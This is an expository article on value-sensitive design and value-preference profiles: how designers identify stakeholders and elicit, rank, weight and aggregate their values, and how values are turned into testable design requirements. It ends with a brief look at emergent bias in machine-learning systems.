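# Value-sensitive design and value-preference profiles: building stakeholders' values into AI systems

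## Values, preferences and profiles: the basic ideas

Value-sensitive design (VSD) is a method for taking the values of the people a technology affects into account while designing it. A value-preference profile, or profile, records how a person or group ranks or weights a set of values in a given setting, in a form a computer system can act on. Researchers who study how people use computers developed VSD, while researchers who build artificial agents developed profiles. Both are relevant when a system acts for several people who do not all want the same thing.

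A *value tension* is a case in which serving one value, or one person's values, sets back another. Suppose a home energy assistant, a program with access to the weather forecast, hourly electricity prices and the thermostats, decides when to heat a house shared by three people. Ruth works at home and feels the cold. Tom pays the bills. Ines can tolerate a chill and rarely thinks about the bill, but she wants to set the temperature of her own room and resents finding it changed. On a winter night, electricity is cheapest at four in the morning. If the assistant heats the house then, Tom saves money, but the kitchen has begun to cool by the time Ruth comes down, and Ines has had no say because she was asleep. If it waits until seven, Ruth is warm but Tom pays more. If it waits for instructions, Ines is content, but the other two may not be.

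### The vocabulary

*Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, a 2006 chapter by Friedman, Kahn and Borning, uses "value" more broadly than its everyday sense of price, to mean "what a person or group of people consider important in life". Its examples range from friendship and clean air to morning tea. *Value Sensitive Design* (Friedman and Hendry, 2019) keeps this broad definition but emphasizes ethics and morality. It still includes other values because everyday matters can become moral ones. Wearing a bathrobe at home is a personal choice, for example, but many people would find it disrespectful at a dignitary's funeral. Similarly, the temperature of a bedroom is usually up to its occupant, but it becomes a moral matter when the occupant is a newborn baby.

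A *value* in this sense also gives a person reasons for action. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) takes this idea from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler. Someone who values privacy, for example, will count a decision's effect on privacy as a consideration in making it. The paper adds that finding out what people value belongs to descriptive ethics, which describes what guides people without judging whether it should.

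Friedman and Hendry report two criticisms of that restraint. Some moral philosophers find VSD's definition too thin because it does not settle which values are worth serving, while researchers who study particular cultures and communities suspect that it treats too much as universal. Friedman and Hendry respond by leaving the choice of ethical theory to each project. Designers can work with this, but it means that a profile can record a bad value as accurately as a good one.

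A *preference* is a liking for one thing over another. Ruth may prefer 21 degrees to 18, which is a preference between options. She may also care more about comfort than about cost, which is a preference between values. A profile records this second kind of preference.

A *norm* is a rule about what people or machines in a shared setting must, may or must not do, such as "nobody heats an empty room". Groups can derive norms from their values, though two households that both value thrift may adopt different rules. A *design requirement* is a property the system must have, stated so that one can check whether it has it. For example, "when a resident sets a thermostat by hand, the assistant leaves that setting alone until the resident releases it" is a design requirement, because a tester can turn the dial and see whether the assistant changes the setting. "Respect self-determination" is too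 vague to check in this way.

*Stakeholders* are the people whom a system affects. Direct stakeholders use the system or its output, while indirect stakeholders are affected but rarely or never use either. Friedman and colleagues give the example of computerised medical records, whose designers have often considered insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses but given too little thought to the patients, whose privacy is at stake. In the house, the three residents are direct stakeholders, and the neighbour who sleeps on the other side of the wall from the heat pump is an indirect one. A person can be both, like a town planner who uses a traffic simulation at work and lives beside the road it helps to plan.

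### Why a choice does not reveal a value

Someone who sees only that Tom has put solar panels on his roof cannot tell why he did it. Liscio and colleagues use the same example to show that a person who installs panels may have acted for the sake of sustainability, economy, both or neither. Tom might be concerned about the climate, or he might have seen his neighbours' panels and liked the look of them.

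The difference becomes clear when circumstances change. If the subsidy ends, Tom will probably buy no more panels if he wanted cheap power, but he still might if he wanted clean power. Similarly, an official who knows which trade-offs led citizens to support a solar subsidy can use that knowledge in the next energy decision, while a count of the supporters is of little use beyond the subsidy itself.

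People also make mistakes. If Tom turns the heating down and then shivers all evening, he may care a lot about cost, or he may have misread the dial. What people do depends on what they want and how well they act on it. Sören Mindermann and Stuart Armstrong, whom Liscio and colleagues cite, have argued that an observer cannot recover both from behaviour alone, which suggests that inferring what someone wants also requires an assumption about how they decide.

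Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023) warn in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* that direct questions about values often bring incomplete and hypothetical answers that do not match what people do in real life. They prefer to observe what people do and also collect the reasons people give for doing it. A *motivation* is a reason a person gives, in their own words, for a particular choice. Motivations do not always fit the choices they accompany. For example, a citizen may back a policy that most of its supporters favour for the sake of sustainability, but write only about money.

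### Where VSD came from, and its claim about technology

VSD began in the early 1990s, as personal computers and then the Web spread computing from universities and large firms to homes and schools. According to Friedman and Hendry, philosophers and social scientists had by then written a good deal about computers and values but given engineers little guidance, and the two research communities that did guide design focused mostly on the workplace. The method descends from a 1992 paper on human agency and responsible system design by the computer scientist Batya Friedman and the psychologist Peter Kahn. Friedman introduced the name in a 1996 article. "Value-centered design" had been another candidate, but it seemed to imply that values would override every other consideration, whereas the method, with its conceptual, empirical and technical investigations, was meant to run alongside ordinary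 engineering. In 1999 Friedman and Kahn joined the computer scientist Alan Borning at the University of Washington, where they set up a laboratory for the work.

Value-sensitive design rests on the claim that technology is not value-neutral. Friedman and colleagues take what they call an interactional view, in which a technology's features make some values easier to serve and others harder, while the outcome also depends on what its users are trying to do. A screwdriver is made for screws and can also serve as a poker or pry bar, but it is useless as a pillow. An online calendar that displays everyone's appointments in detail helps an organisation hold its staff to account but makes privacy difficult. Friedman and colleagues reject both the view that the values designers build into a device take effect whoever uses it and the view that the device is inert and social forces alone determine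 the outcome.

Brey (2009) traces this part of VSD to the idea of embedded values in the philosophy of technology, which he defends against several common objections. The calendar example is enough to establish that features favour some values over others, but not the stronger claim that designers determine the outcome. Friedman and Hendry do not believe that stronger claim, because norms, incentives, marketing and people's refusal to use a technology all change its effects.

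The modest claim is enough for the energy assistant. If its makers give no thought to values and program it to buy electricity when the price is lowest, they have built an assistant that suits Tom. Any heating schedule strikes some balance between comfort, cost and self-determination, even if nobody wrote that balance down. A profile records the balance so that the residents can read it and object.

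### Three forms of profile

Researchers who build artificial agents usually call a profile a *value system*. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) distinguishes models that weight values from models that only rank them. A profile can also be a description in words.

A *ranking* puts the values in order. Liscio and colleagues define a value system as a pair ⟨V, R⟩, where V is a non-empty set of values and R is a person's ranking of them. The basic relation, v₁ ≽ v₂, means that the person holds v₁ to be at least as important as v₂. It has to meet three conditions:

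- It is reflexive: every value is at least as important as itself.
- It is transitive: if comfort ≽ cost and cost ≽ self-determination, then comfort ≽ self-determination.
- It is total: for any two values, the relation holds in at least one direction.

If the relation holds in both directions, the values tie, written v₁ ∼ v₂. If it holds in only one, the person strictly prefers one value to the other, written v₁ ≻ v₂. Ruth's ranking might be comfort ≻ cost ∼ self-determination. Totality is the demanding condition, because it requires that any two values be comparable. Someone might sincerely say that money and freedom cannot be compared, which is different from calling them equal. Liscio and colleagues concede this but keep the condition as a first step, because combining incomplete orders fairly is hard.

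A ranking of values doesn't show how much more one matters than another. If the assistant knows only that Ruth puts comfort first, it cannot work out whether half a degree of warmth is worth doubling the bill. *Weights* add this information. Suppose that Ruth and her brother both put comfort first, cost second and self-determination third, but her weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and his are 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. One plan fully serves cost and self-determination but does nothing for comfort, and another does the reverse. Her brother would choose the first plan (0.6 against 0.4) and Ruth the second (0.7 against 0.3). A ranking can always be derived from weights, but not the other way round. However, few people could say whether their own weight for comfort is 0.7 or 0.6, so the numbers may look more exact than Ruth's preferences really are.

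The third form is a *description in words*. Ines might write: "Leave my room alone unless I am away for more than a day. In the rest of the house I don't mind what you do, but tell me afterwards." Neither a ranking nor a set of weights can express the exception about being away, and Ines can check whether the text is right. However, the text has to be interpreted, which a conventional heating controller cannot do. A language model, a program trained to read and write ordinary text, can try, but it may interpret "leave alone" slightly differently from how she meant it.

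Any kind of profile applies to a particular setting. Liscio and colleagues give the example of someone who generally puts freedom above safety but reverses the order during a pandemic. Ruth's profile for heating is weak evidence of how she would weigh comfort against cost when booking a flight.

### Value inference: from behaviour to profiles

Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023) use the term *value inference* for finding out which values matter and how people prioritise them, and they divide it into three steps. The data for this is behaviour, by which they mean people's actions and the justifications people offer.

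| Step | Takes in | Gives out | In the house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Actions and justifications | A list of the values relevant to the setting | Comfort, cost, self-determination |
| Estimation | Actions and justifications, and the list | A profile for each person | Ruth puts comfort first, Tom cost, Ines self-determination |
| Aggregation | The individual profiles | One profile for the group, or several | A profile for the household |

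Liscio and colleagues argue that *identification* should focus on values specific to the context. They find the lists of basic human values that psychologists and ethicists have drawn up to fit any culture too generic for practical applications. VSD researchers look for context-specific values among the people concerned. One team used sensory ethnography, a close study of how people experience their surroundings, to identify the values of people who lived with a smart home energy management system. Such studies usually involve few people. Methods that analyse large amounts of text cover many more, but those people take no active part.

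*Estimation* has traditionally meant a survey based on a fixed list, whose questions aren't tied to any particular situation. Inverse reinforcement learning, a family of algorithms that infer people's goals from their observed actions, doesn't need a questionnaire, but it has the problem of Tom's misread dial. These weaknesses explain the interest in motivations.

*Aggregation* is partly an ethical problem, because someone has to decide whether the common profile should stay close to the majority or avoid being too far from the person who differs most. A single consensus may also represent nobody if people fall into distinct camps. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (2026) therefore aims to compute several agreements, one for each group. This may not be possible when the groups must share one system, as in a household with one boiler.

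Errors in each step carry over to the next. If the list of values omits quiet, no estimate will show that a resident cares about it, and no household profile will contain it. Liscio and colleagues imagine a citizen called Amber, who takes part in an online consultation on Covid-19 rules and whose estimated profile differs noticeably from society's. The list may lack something she cares about, the system may have misread what she did, or she may deny that she differs from the rest, which would call the aggregation into question. Each case needs a different remedy, and they want people like Amber to help find it by reflecting on their own values and arguing with others, rather than leaving a program to adjust the process entirely by itself. The framework is a proposal, and the paper reports no experiment with it as a whole.

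Later researchers have adopted the three steps, but *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that value inference does not cover value learning, the problem of finding out how far a given decision serves a given value. The assistant might hold a perfect record of Ruth's priorities and still be unable to tell whether heating at four leaves the kitchen warm enough by eight for her to call it comfortable.

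## How value-sensitive design finds stakeholders and their values

Before estimating people's profiles, someone has to decide whose profiles to estimate and which values to include. In VSD, designers make these decisions through conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. In *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017) prescribe no fixed order for the three and expect designers to move back and forth between them during the project.

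### The three investigations

Designers can carry out most of a *conceptual investigation* at a desk. They ask whom the technology will affect, how it could help or harm each group, and which values those benefits and harms involve. Some harms clearly involve a particular value, as an invasion of privacy does, while others take more thought. A companion robot may improve its user's psychological welfare, but it also raises questions about accountability and whether the robot deserves moral consideration. The designers then write a working definition of each value in a few sentences and look for possible conflicts between them. For the energy assistant, they might define self-determination as a resident's control over the temperature of her own room, and note that it conflicts with keeping costs low whenever the cheapest plan involves cooling that room.

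In an *empirical investigation*, designers study the people concerned to check their desk work. They can use any social science method, including interviews, surveys, experiments and long-term observation. They want to know how people experience the technology and which values people put first when two conflict. Suppose the designers learn that Ines doesn't mind a cool room but objects to the assistant logging when she is in it. They would then have to add privacy to their list, define it, and reconsider whether Tom should be able to read the log.

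A *technical investigation* concerns the technology itself. Designers may examine an existing system to see which values its features help or hinder, or design new features to serve values they have identified. Friedman and her collaborators did both with cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise returning visitors. In conceptual work, they had divided informed consent into disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement. They used this model to find shortcomings in the Web browsers of 1995 to 1999, and built an add-on for the Mozilla browser that let people manage cookies as they arose. Other teams move from values to features with a values hierarchy, a diagram that links values to norms and norms to design requirements.

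Technical choices can also help one group while harming another, so designers return to empirical work. Researchers put live video of an outdoor scene on screens in windowless offices. The view may have benefited the office workers physiologically, but it could intrude on the privacy and security of the people walking through the scene, especially women. The researchers therefore studied the opinions of both the people watching and the people on camera.

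Published projects rarely report going back in this way. *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence* (Cociancig and Heuer, 2026) reviewed 37 studies that applied VSD to AI systems. Of these, 34 included a conceptual investigation and 21 included all three kinds, but only one reported repeating any of them. Some teams may have repeated a step without mentioning it, but an earlier review by Winkler and Spiekermann, cited by Cociancig and Heuer, also found explicit repetition in only four of 17 projects outside AI. *Value-sensitive design and global digital health* (2020) suggests that the division into three investigations may be part of the cause, because it can lead designers to think they can settle the key moral values before they know the local setting. In the household, a team that settled the values first would deliver an assistant with a log that Tom can read.

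### Whom to include, and whom to leave out

Direct stakeholders are usually easy to find because they use the system, but finding indirect stakeholders takes more imagination. The designers of a phone application for bus passengers, for example, identified the drivers as an important group. Another team studied software that parents could use to monitor their teenagers' phones. A parent who reads a daughter's messages also reads her friends' messages, so the researchers asked participants to take the role of a parent who uses the software, and then of a parent whose child's friend has a monitored phone.

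Friedman and colleagues advise designers to list as many indirect groups as they can, then give priority to people whom the system affects strongly, particularly if a moral issue is involved, and to large groups whom it affects somewhat. For the energy assistant, the full list might include the neighbour beside the heat pump, a cleaner who works while the residents are out and the heating is low, and the electricity company's other customers. The neighbour may lose sleep and the cleaner may be cold all morning, so both belong in the analysis. One household's heating makes almost no difference to the other customers, so the designers could defend leaving them out, unless a million homes bought the assistant and their heat pumps all started at four in the morning.

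VSD requires designers to justify including each group, by argument or evidence, and Friedman and colleagues consider it equally important to explain why others are left out. Outsiders can then challenge an omission. However, VSD offers little help with deciding whom to include. The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits has criticised it for giving no clear guidance on how to identify stakeholders, and Friedman and colleagues themselves list deciding whom to leave out among the problems that need new methods. Cociancig and Heuer found that studies of AI systems rarely explain how stakeholders were chosen.

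Identifying stakeholders doesn't guarantee that designers will hear their views. Workers on an assembly line may have little control over a system that affects them and fear the consequences of criticising it, so designers need to make it as safe as possible for them to speak. When people cannot easily take part because of a physical or cognitive impairment, Friedman and colleagues want members of the same group to represent them, or advocates if that is impossible.

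Designers also have their own values. Under VSD, they should keep these separate from stakeholders' values and from the values the project has openly undertaken to support. The team behind UrbanSim, a simulation for planning land use and transport, personally leaned towards protecting the environment. But they had committed the project to treating the environment even-handedly alongside other concerns such as economic development, so they scheduled regular design reviews to check that they were doing so.

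Researchers may also publish an account of their background, as Alan Borning and Michael Muller recommended in 2012. One team worked in Rwanda with recorded interviews about the tribunal for the 1994 genocide. Its members described their nationalities and professions, and stated that the work was independent of the Rwandan government, the tribunal and the United Nations. Readers can use such an account to see where to look for bias, but it cannot show whether the researchers kept bias out of the work.

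### Methods for finding out what people value

Friedman and colleagues survey 14 methods that VSD researchers have invented or substantially adapted. Some are used to identify stakeholders and separate the sources of values, as the UrbanSim team did. The largest group is *elicitation* methods, which get people to express their values, choices or reasons. These include value-oriented interviews, in which researchers ask for a judgement and then the reason behind it, but many elicitation methods don't rely on direct questions.

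One method is to write stories about a technology in use. Researchers asked homeless young people to describe how a mobile phone could help keep someone like them safe. One young man would have used it to record police officers who harassed him. A young woman said that holding a phone to her ear while hitchhiking would put off dangerous drivers. Another man doubted that phones made anyone safer, because a person who reported a crime might get beaten up for it later. A designer who had only written "safety" on a list would probably have thought of emergency calls, which this man considered dangerous.

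Drawings can show that people mean different things by the same words. When researchers asked people to sketch a secure Web connection, one drew information that was encrypted on its way between computers, while another drew a protected place on the Web. Rough physical models similarly help researchers learn what people think of devices that do not exist yet. For example, patients with implanted heart devices looked at mock-ups of several ways to protect those devices from attackers while still giving medical staff access. One was a bracelet printed with a password, and another was a tattoo of the password in ink visible only under ultraviolet light.

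Researchers can also vary one feature of a question at a time. In a study of online public records, they asked how comfortable people would be with searches by state, city, neighbourhood and home address. The answers show how specific a search can get before people object, which a single question about privacy would not reveal.

Other methods help researchers analyse what they have collected. They may write a coding manual, which defines categories for sorting people's answers and gives examples of each. The manual for the study of cameras in a public plaza was 36 pages long. They may also spend a long time with a community. One researcher did this in an ecovillage, where email made it harder for residents with little money or technical skill to get the same information as everyone else. To choose between designs, researchers can use value dams and flows, discarding options that even a few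 people strongly oppose and favouring those that many like.

VSD researchers also look for solutions outside the technology. At a large software company, employees were to share code and answer one another's questions in a common system, which put their privacy and reputations at risk. The designers let people post anonymously and worked on management's policy, including whether contributions would count in annual performance reviews. Finally, a pack of 32 prompt cards is meant for use at any stage of a project.

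Researchers often combine these methods. A later team gave 11 of the stories about phones and safety to homeless young people, service providers and police officers who had each designed a phone. The participants picked a story and considered whether their design needed to change. One person's experience could thus influence a design by someone who had not shared it.

### A list of values, or open questions

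Designers can start from values that others have already identified or wait to see which ones stakeholders bring up. The best-known starting point is Friedman and Kahn's list, to which VSD researchers later added courtesy. Cociancig and Heuer give its thirteen values as privacy, autonomy, informed consent, trust, accountability, human welfare, identity, calmness, courtesy, environmental sustainability, freedom from bias, ownership and property, and universal usability, meaning that everyone can use the system.

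A list saves time and helps designers justify the work to an employer who isn't used to it. It also includes values that stakeholders may not mention because they take them for granted or don't know what a system does. But Friedman and colleagues admit that any list is incomplete, and that people can misuse it to favour the listed values over others that matter just as much. Among the household's values, for example, self-determination corresponds to autonomy and comfort is arguably part of welfare, but cost has no entry of its own.

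Researchers who work *bottom-up* let the values emerge from what people say and do in a particular setting. *Addressing Value Tensions in the Design of Technologies to Support Older Persons* (2025) describes the choice between the two approaches as a dispute within VSD and notes that a fixed list covers widely accepted values but overlooks those specific to a context. A fixed list can also serve as a prompt. Van Gaans-Riteco, Stoop and colleagues, in *An instrument to facilitate value-driven conversations on surveillance technology*, made ten cards from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of basic human values and used them in conversations about monitoring people with dementia in nursing homes. The cards helped people explain what they considered most important but could not show whether ten values were enough.

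### Forty-four values in dementia care

Researchers at the University Medical Center Rostock in Germany used the bottom-up approach to study a closely related subject, assistive technology for people with dementia in hospitals and nursing homes. They interviewed ten residents or patients with cognitive impairment, ten relatives and ten healthcare professionals. The residents and patients were 84 years old on average, and most had mild to moderate dementia.

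The interviewers asked about daily life and did not present a list of values. Residents and patients described what they liked to do, what they needed help with and what had been hardest to get used to in the institution. From 167 passages in the transcripts, the researchers extracted 44 values, which they grouped under 18 core values. A second researcher checked the passages and agreed with the first in about 91 per cent of cases. The researchers did not find ten of the 44 values in the earlier literature on dementia and healthcare. However, the interviewees had not named the values themselves. The researchers had to decide, for example, that a remark about waiting for an unknown nurse was about trust or continuity.

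The researchers then drew a network of how the core values support or oppose one another. Caring and empathy had the most connections. They often supported other values but could also oppose autonomy, as when relatives became overprotective or placed someone in a nursing home without consent. Caring and empathy could also conflict with honesty. One woman told her husband that he was in rehabilitation when he was in a nursing home. An occupational therapist described a conflict with justice, because one or two residents took up most of her time and the others didn't get their share. The researchers considered privacy, autonomy and authenticity the most endangered values.

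Residents complained that they did not know who would come to help them, had to eat with strangers and could not get a newspaper. Relatives talked about hiding their feelings and falling short of their own expectations. Professionals said that they lacked time and that routines left little room for individual needs. But these are individual quotations, and the researchers combined all 30 interviews into a single network of values. They left it to later studies to establish which values each group puts first. Their work therefore provides a list of values for building profiles, but does not show whether a nurse's profile would differ from a patient's.

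Finally, the researchers used the interviews to devise four uses of technology. In one, a smartwatch notices that a resident has got up at night, switches on lights, guides her to the bathroom and alerts a nurse, who can speak to her over an intercom before deciding whether to come. Together, the four devices served 14 of the 18 core values. They did not serve peace, authenticity, justice, or caring and empathy, one of which was the value at the centre of the network. The researchers hoped that machines might still help indirectly by freeing staff to spend more time with residents, but that depends on how the institution uses the time, which the designers do not control.

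### Four values in prayer

The more recent *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer* (Kwon, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) studied prayer, a practice in which many people might not want technology at all. Eight Korean Christians kept a diary of their prayers for two weeks, recording where they prayed, what they said, how they felt and how an imaginary magical tool might help. From the diaries and from interviews before and after, the researchers identified four values: self-reflection, serenity, community and authenticity. Authenticity meant sincerity and a genuine connection with God.

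They then designed four imaginary AI systems. *Daily Thankful* would search a user's messages, posts and photographs for things to be grateful for. *Prayer of the Past* would print an old entry from the user's prayer journal at seemingly random moments, *Question for Your Prayer* would ask probing questions, and *Prayer of the Other* would show related prayers by other people. Twenty-one Korean Christians, five of whom had also kept diaries, read a page about each system and discussed it in an interview. For each system, between 9 and 14 of the 21 said they were willing to use it.

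The participants' objections were more informative than these numbers. *Daily Thankful* was meant to support self-reflection, but several participants thought the whole point of the prayer was to look back over the day for reasons to be grateful. If the AI did this for them, it would take away that reflection. Some liked the probing questions because they could tell a machine what they would not tell another person. One participant felt as if a very analytical person were interviewing her. Others did not want anything to come between them and God, however well it worked.

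Kwon and colleagues concluded that AI systems for such purposes should leave people in charge of their own reflection, and that designers should treat deciding not to use AI as a legitimate outcome. The participants had only read about the systems, so their answers show their expectations rather than their experience. The researchers also concede that they began with one design per value and did not systematically explore alternatives. They describe their own backgrounds, as VSD recommends. The first author, for example, is a Korean Catholic who says he has limited experience of communal religious life.

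The study offers a good test of the thirteen-value list. The list includes calmness, which is close to serenity, but not self-reflection or authenticity towards God, so a designer who relied on it might have built *Daily Thankful* without seeing the objection. A designer who relied only on the diaries could have overlooked privacy, which is on the list but not among the four values from the diaries, even though *Daily Thankful* would read its users' messages. A shared label also doesn't guarantee agreement. Some participants found that praying aloud with others deepened their faith, while others said that an audience made them insincere, so "community" would mean something desirable in one person's profile and something to avoid in another's.

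### The charge of cultural bias

Critics also suspect that the list presents one culture's values as universal. Friedman and Hendry acknowledge that it is rooted in deontology, which judges actions by duties and rights, and in consequentialism, which judges them by their results. Both are prominent in Western moral philosophy. In 2012 Borning, who had helped to develop VSD, and Muller urged VSD researchers to tone down claims about universal values and to explain the context that any list of values, including VSD's own, came from.

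Friedman's position has shifted. According to Cociancig and Heuer, she and Kahn were vaguely open to universal values in the early 2000s, and a later publication held that some values are universal. In 2019 Friedman and Hendry wrote that VSD "does not articulate a definitive answer" to the question. They defend the list only as an incomplete starting point. This answers the charge at the level of theory, but in practice a starting point still influences what designers look for, particularly if they never repeat the conceptual investigation.

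It is difficult to say how far the list is biased, because few of the studies described here test it. VSD researchers interviewed people in the United States and later in Sweden about cameras in a public plaza, but both countries are Western. Even the more open studies depend on language. The Rostock researchers changed "charity" to "altruism" and "integration" to "social inclusion" when they translated their values from German, and they warn that the meanings do not match exactly. *From value to norm sensitive design* goes further, drawing on research in moral and cultural psychology to argue that values alone cannot guide design across cultures in the way VSD expects. For example, two households may both value respect, but one expects children to speak up about the heating while the other expects them to accept their grandfather's decision. A designer who recorded only the value would not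 know which rule to build in.

### Is a value right because someone holds it?

Suppose a company offers to make a talking device for the man who believes he is in rehabilitation. His wife wants the device to repeat her story when he asks where he is, because the truth would upset him. An interviewer can learn from her that she values his peace of mind above honesty, but not whether she is right to.

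In *What Values in Design?*, Manders-Huits (2010) argues that VSD as a whole risks the *naturalistic fallacy* because designers use empirical findings to guide moral decisions. In this debate, the fallacy means concluding that something ought to be so because it is so. She also argues that VSD leaves the concept of value too vague and has no ethical theory to justify trade-offs. Jacobs and Huldtgren (2018), in *Why value sensitive design needs ethical commitments*, address the criticism that, without such a theory, designers cannot tell genuine moral values from stakeholders' mere preferences.

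One remedy would be to separate moral values from other values at the start. *Value-sensitive design and global digital health* recommends this, arguing that moral values override the rest, so things like cost and user satisfaction should count only as factors in a trade-off. The separation is difficult because whether a preference is a moral matter can depend on who is affected, as with the newborn's bedroom.

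Jacobs and Huldtgren propose adding a *mid-level* ethical theory to VSD, meaning a set of principles more specific than a complete moral philosophy and more general than rules for a single case. Such principles are attractive, according to *Bridging the Theory-Practice Gap*, because people who disagree about the highest level of moral theory can often agree on them. A utilitarian and a believer in natural rights can both accept that a surgeon needs the patient's consent, although they would give different reasons. Jacobs has since developed capability sensitive design, which bases its moral standard on what people are really able to do and be. Aimee van Wynsberghe, who studies the ethics of care robots, had already built a version of VSD on care ethics. According to *Parity and the Resolution of Value Conflicts in Design* (2022), her framework rests on attentiveness, responsibility, competence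 and responsiveness, along with close attention to the setting.

A theory would help with some cases. If relatives wanted a device that ignored a patient's calls for help, all four of van Wynsberghe's elements would count against it, whatever the relatives valued. The wife's lie is harder because attentiveness to her husband's distress might justify it, while responsibility towards him might require the truth. *Parity and the Resolution of Value Conflicts in Design* observes that the framework seems to assume that its moral elements and enough detail about the context will resolve any conflict. The wife's case gives some reason to doubt that assumption.

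Friedman and Hendry reply that moral discourse is "rife with disagreement", and that VSD remains adaptable because it doesn't take sides. Van Wynsberghe's work supports them, since she could add care ethics without removing some other theory. VSD also doesn't require designers to accept every value they find. The UrbanSim team held to its commitment to even-handedness against its own members' leanings, and it had not derived that commitment from a count of what planners and residents wanted. So VSD can accommodate moral judgements that go beyond what stakeholders say, but the critics are right that it does not explain how to justify them.

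*Ethics and Values in Design* (2021) points out that proposals of this kind give designers a great deal of power, because they decide which moral theory applies to their work. Without a theory, designers have much the same power and may use it without noticing. *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* lists as one of the main challenges to VSD that its practitioners obscure their own voice and so claim unearned moral authority. If the theory is explicit, the people affected can at least dispute it. The husband's doctor, for example, could cite a principle the company had published and ask why its device breaks it.

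## How a value becomes a requirement that can be tested

Once designers have a list of values they can defend, they still have to turn it into something a programmer can build and a tester can check. One tool for this is the *values hierarchy*, a diagram with values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft University of Technology, proposed it in 2013. Working down, designers *specify* what a value demands in a particular setting, and then what the system must do to meet that demand. Working up, they take each requirement and ask what they want it *for the sake of*. If nobody can answer, the requirement may be left over from an earlier product, or it may serve a value that nobody has mentioned.

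### From animal welfare to the size of a cage

Van de Poel's main example is the battery cage, in which farmers in industrialised countries keep laying hens. Its designers originally cared most about economic efficiency, so their requirements concerned measures such as eggs per hen and the feed needed to produce them. When critics objected that the cages neglected the hens' welfare, European regulators had to decide what welfare meant for the design of a cage.

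They drew on ethology, the study of how animals behave in natural surroundings. According to ethologists, hens need living space, nests to lay in, somewhere to scratch and bathe in dust, and perches to rest on. Each need became a norm for cage design, and governments then turned the norms into requirements. The Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018), an account of a lecture by van de Poel, includes the figures for living space:

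- **Value:** animal welfare.
- **Norm:** a hen should have enough living space.
- **Design requirements:** at least 450 square centimetres of floor per hen, and a height of 40 centimetres over at least 65 per cent of the area.

An inspector can check both requirements with a tape measure. But 450 square centimetres is a little less than three-quarters of a sheet of A4 paper, so a cage can pass inspection even though the hen's welfare is still in doubt.

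The regulators want each level of the hierarchy for the sake of the one above: floor area for living space, and living space for the hens' welfare. They want welfare for its own sake. The relation runs only one way, since nobody protects welfare in order to provide floor area. *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (2020) argues for keeping values above norms because powerful people can abuse norms. For example, politicians might make total transparency a norm so that they can watch citizens. Designers who started from that norm would go on to specify how much each citizen must disclose. If they first asked what the norm was for, they would have grounds to reject it.

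### Why the steps are not deductions

The norm "a hen should have enough living space" does not logically imply a minimum of 450 square centimetres rather than 600. A farmer and an animal welfare campaigner could both accept the norm and disagree about the number without contradicting themselves. The step from welfare to space, nests and perches isn't a deduction either, because it depends on knowledge of hens and on a judgement about which of their needs matter. So even if everyone agrees that welfare is important, the requirement of 450 square centimetres is only as well justified as the steps that led to it.

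The value itself can also mean several things. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, distinguishes specification from *conceptualisation*, in which designers clarify what a value means in general. In his example of a health app, if privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible and delete it after some time. If privacy means control, the app may collect more, but users need an interface where they can choose who sees what and change this later. If privacy means that information goes only where people find it fitting, such as to their doctor but not to their employer, designers have to find out what people consider fitting and build those rules into the flow of data.

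The Delft Design for Values Institute therefore proposes adding a fourth level to the hierarchy for this step. The extra level could make a difference for the hens, because someone who defined welfare by how hens feel, and measured it by their stress, might arrive at different norms from someone who defined it by natural behaviour.

Several specifications of a value may be reasonable, so in 2013 van de Poel set conditions for an adequate one. Each norm must be an appropriate response to the value, and the norms together must be a sufficient response. "Hens should lay as many eggs as possible" is not an appropriate response to the value of welfare. "Hens should have enough living space" is appropriate but insufficient, since a roomy cage without a nest still frustrates a hen that wants to lay. A design requirement must be more specific than its norm about where it applies, what it aims to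 achieve and which actions will achieve it. More than one specification can meet these conditions, and the conditions don't determine which to choose.

IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide from a European project on digital farming, contains a hierarchy of norms and requirements for autonomy. One norm is that designers should not steer users' decisions. Its requirements are that the system should always show the available options, provide information about rival options and show the pros and cons of each. A tester can easily check whether all the options appear on the screen. But an app that always put its maker's preferred option at the top would pass this check and still steer its users, so the requirements look appropriate but not sufficient.

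The hierarchy helps people locate such disputes but does not settle them. Van de Poel notes that stakeholders may disagree about whether a value is relevant, how important it is, what it means or how to specify it, and that each disagreement may need a different remedy. They may also agree on a requirement for different reasons. Tom and Ines could both accept a requirement that the assistant leave hand-set thermostats alone, Ines because she wants control of her room and Tom because he is tired of arguing about it.

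The hierarchy also assumes that someone should build the product. At the lecture in Delft, an audience member asked whether designers who care about hens should design battery cages at all. According to the Delft Design for Values Institute, van de Poel agreed that this was an important moral question but said his approach did not cover it.

### What machine learning changes

A system that learns from data may change after its designers have tested it, whereas a cage that meets the requirement for floor area today will still meet it next year. The designers also may not know what the system has learned. Umbrello and van de Poel (2021), in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, illustrate these problems with an imaginary tax department that trains an artificial neural network to pick out tax returns to check for fraud. The network is a program that learns how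 much weight to give each piece of information it receives, which might include the amount of tax owed, the exemptions claimed, earlier suspicions of fraud, and the taxpayer's age, sex and address.

One value here is freedom from bias, meaning that the system should not systematically and unfairly discriminate against some people in favour of others. The designers might start by barring ethnicity as an input. But if different ethnic groups tend to live in different districts, the network can use the postcode as a proxy, so the designers may have to bar that too. Bias can also enter through the training data, which may not represent all taxpayers. If the network learns from civil servants' past decisions, it may reproduce their prejudices.

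Even after the department has dealt with all of this, the network may behave as if it followed a biased rule that nobody wrote. Umbrello and van de Poel call such bias *emergent*, because it arises during learning without anyone intending or foreseeing it, and *opaque*, because inspecting the network may not reveal it.

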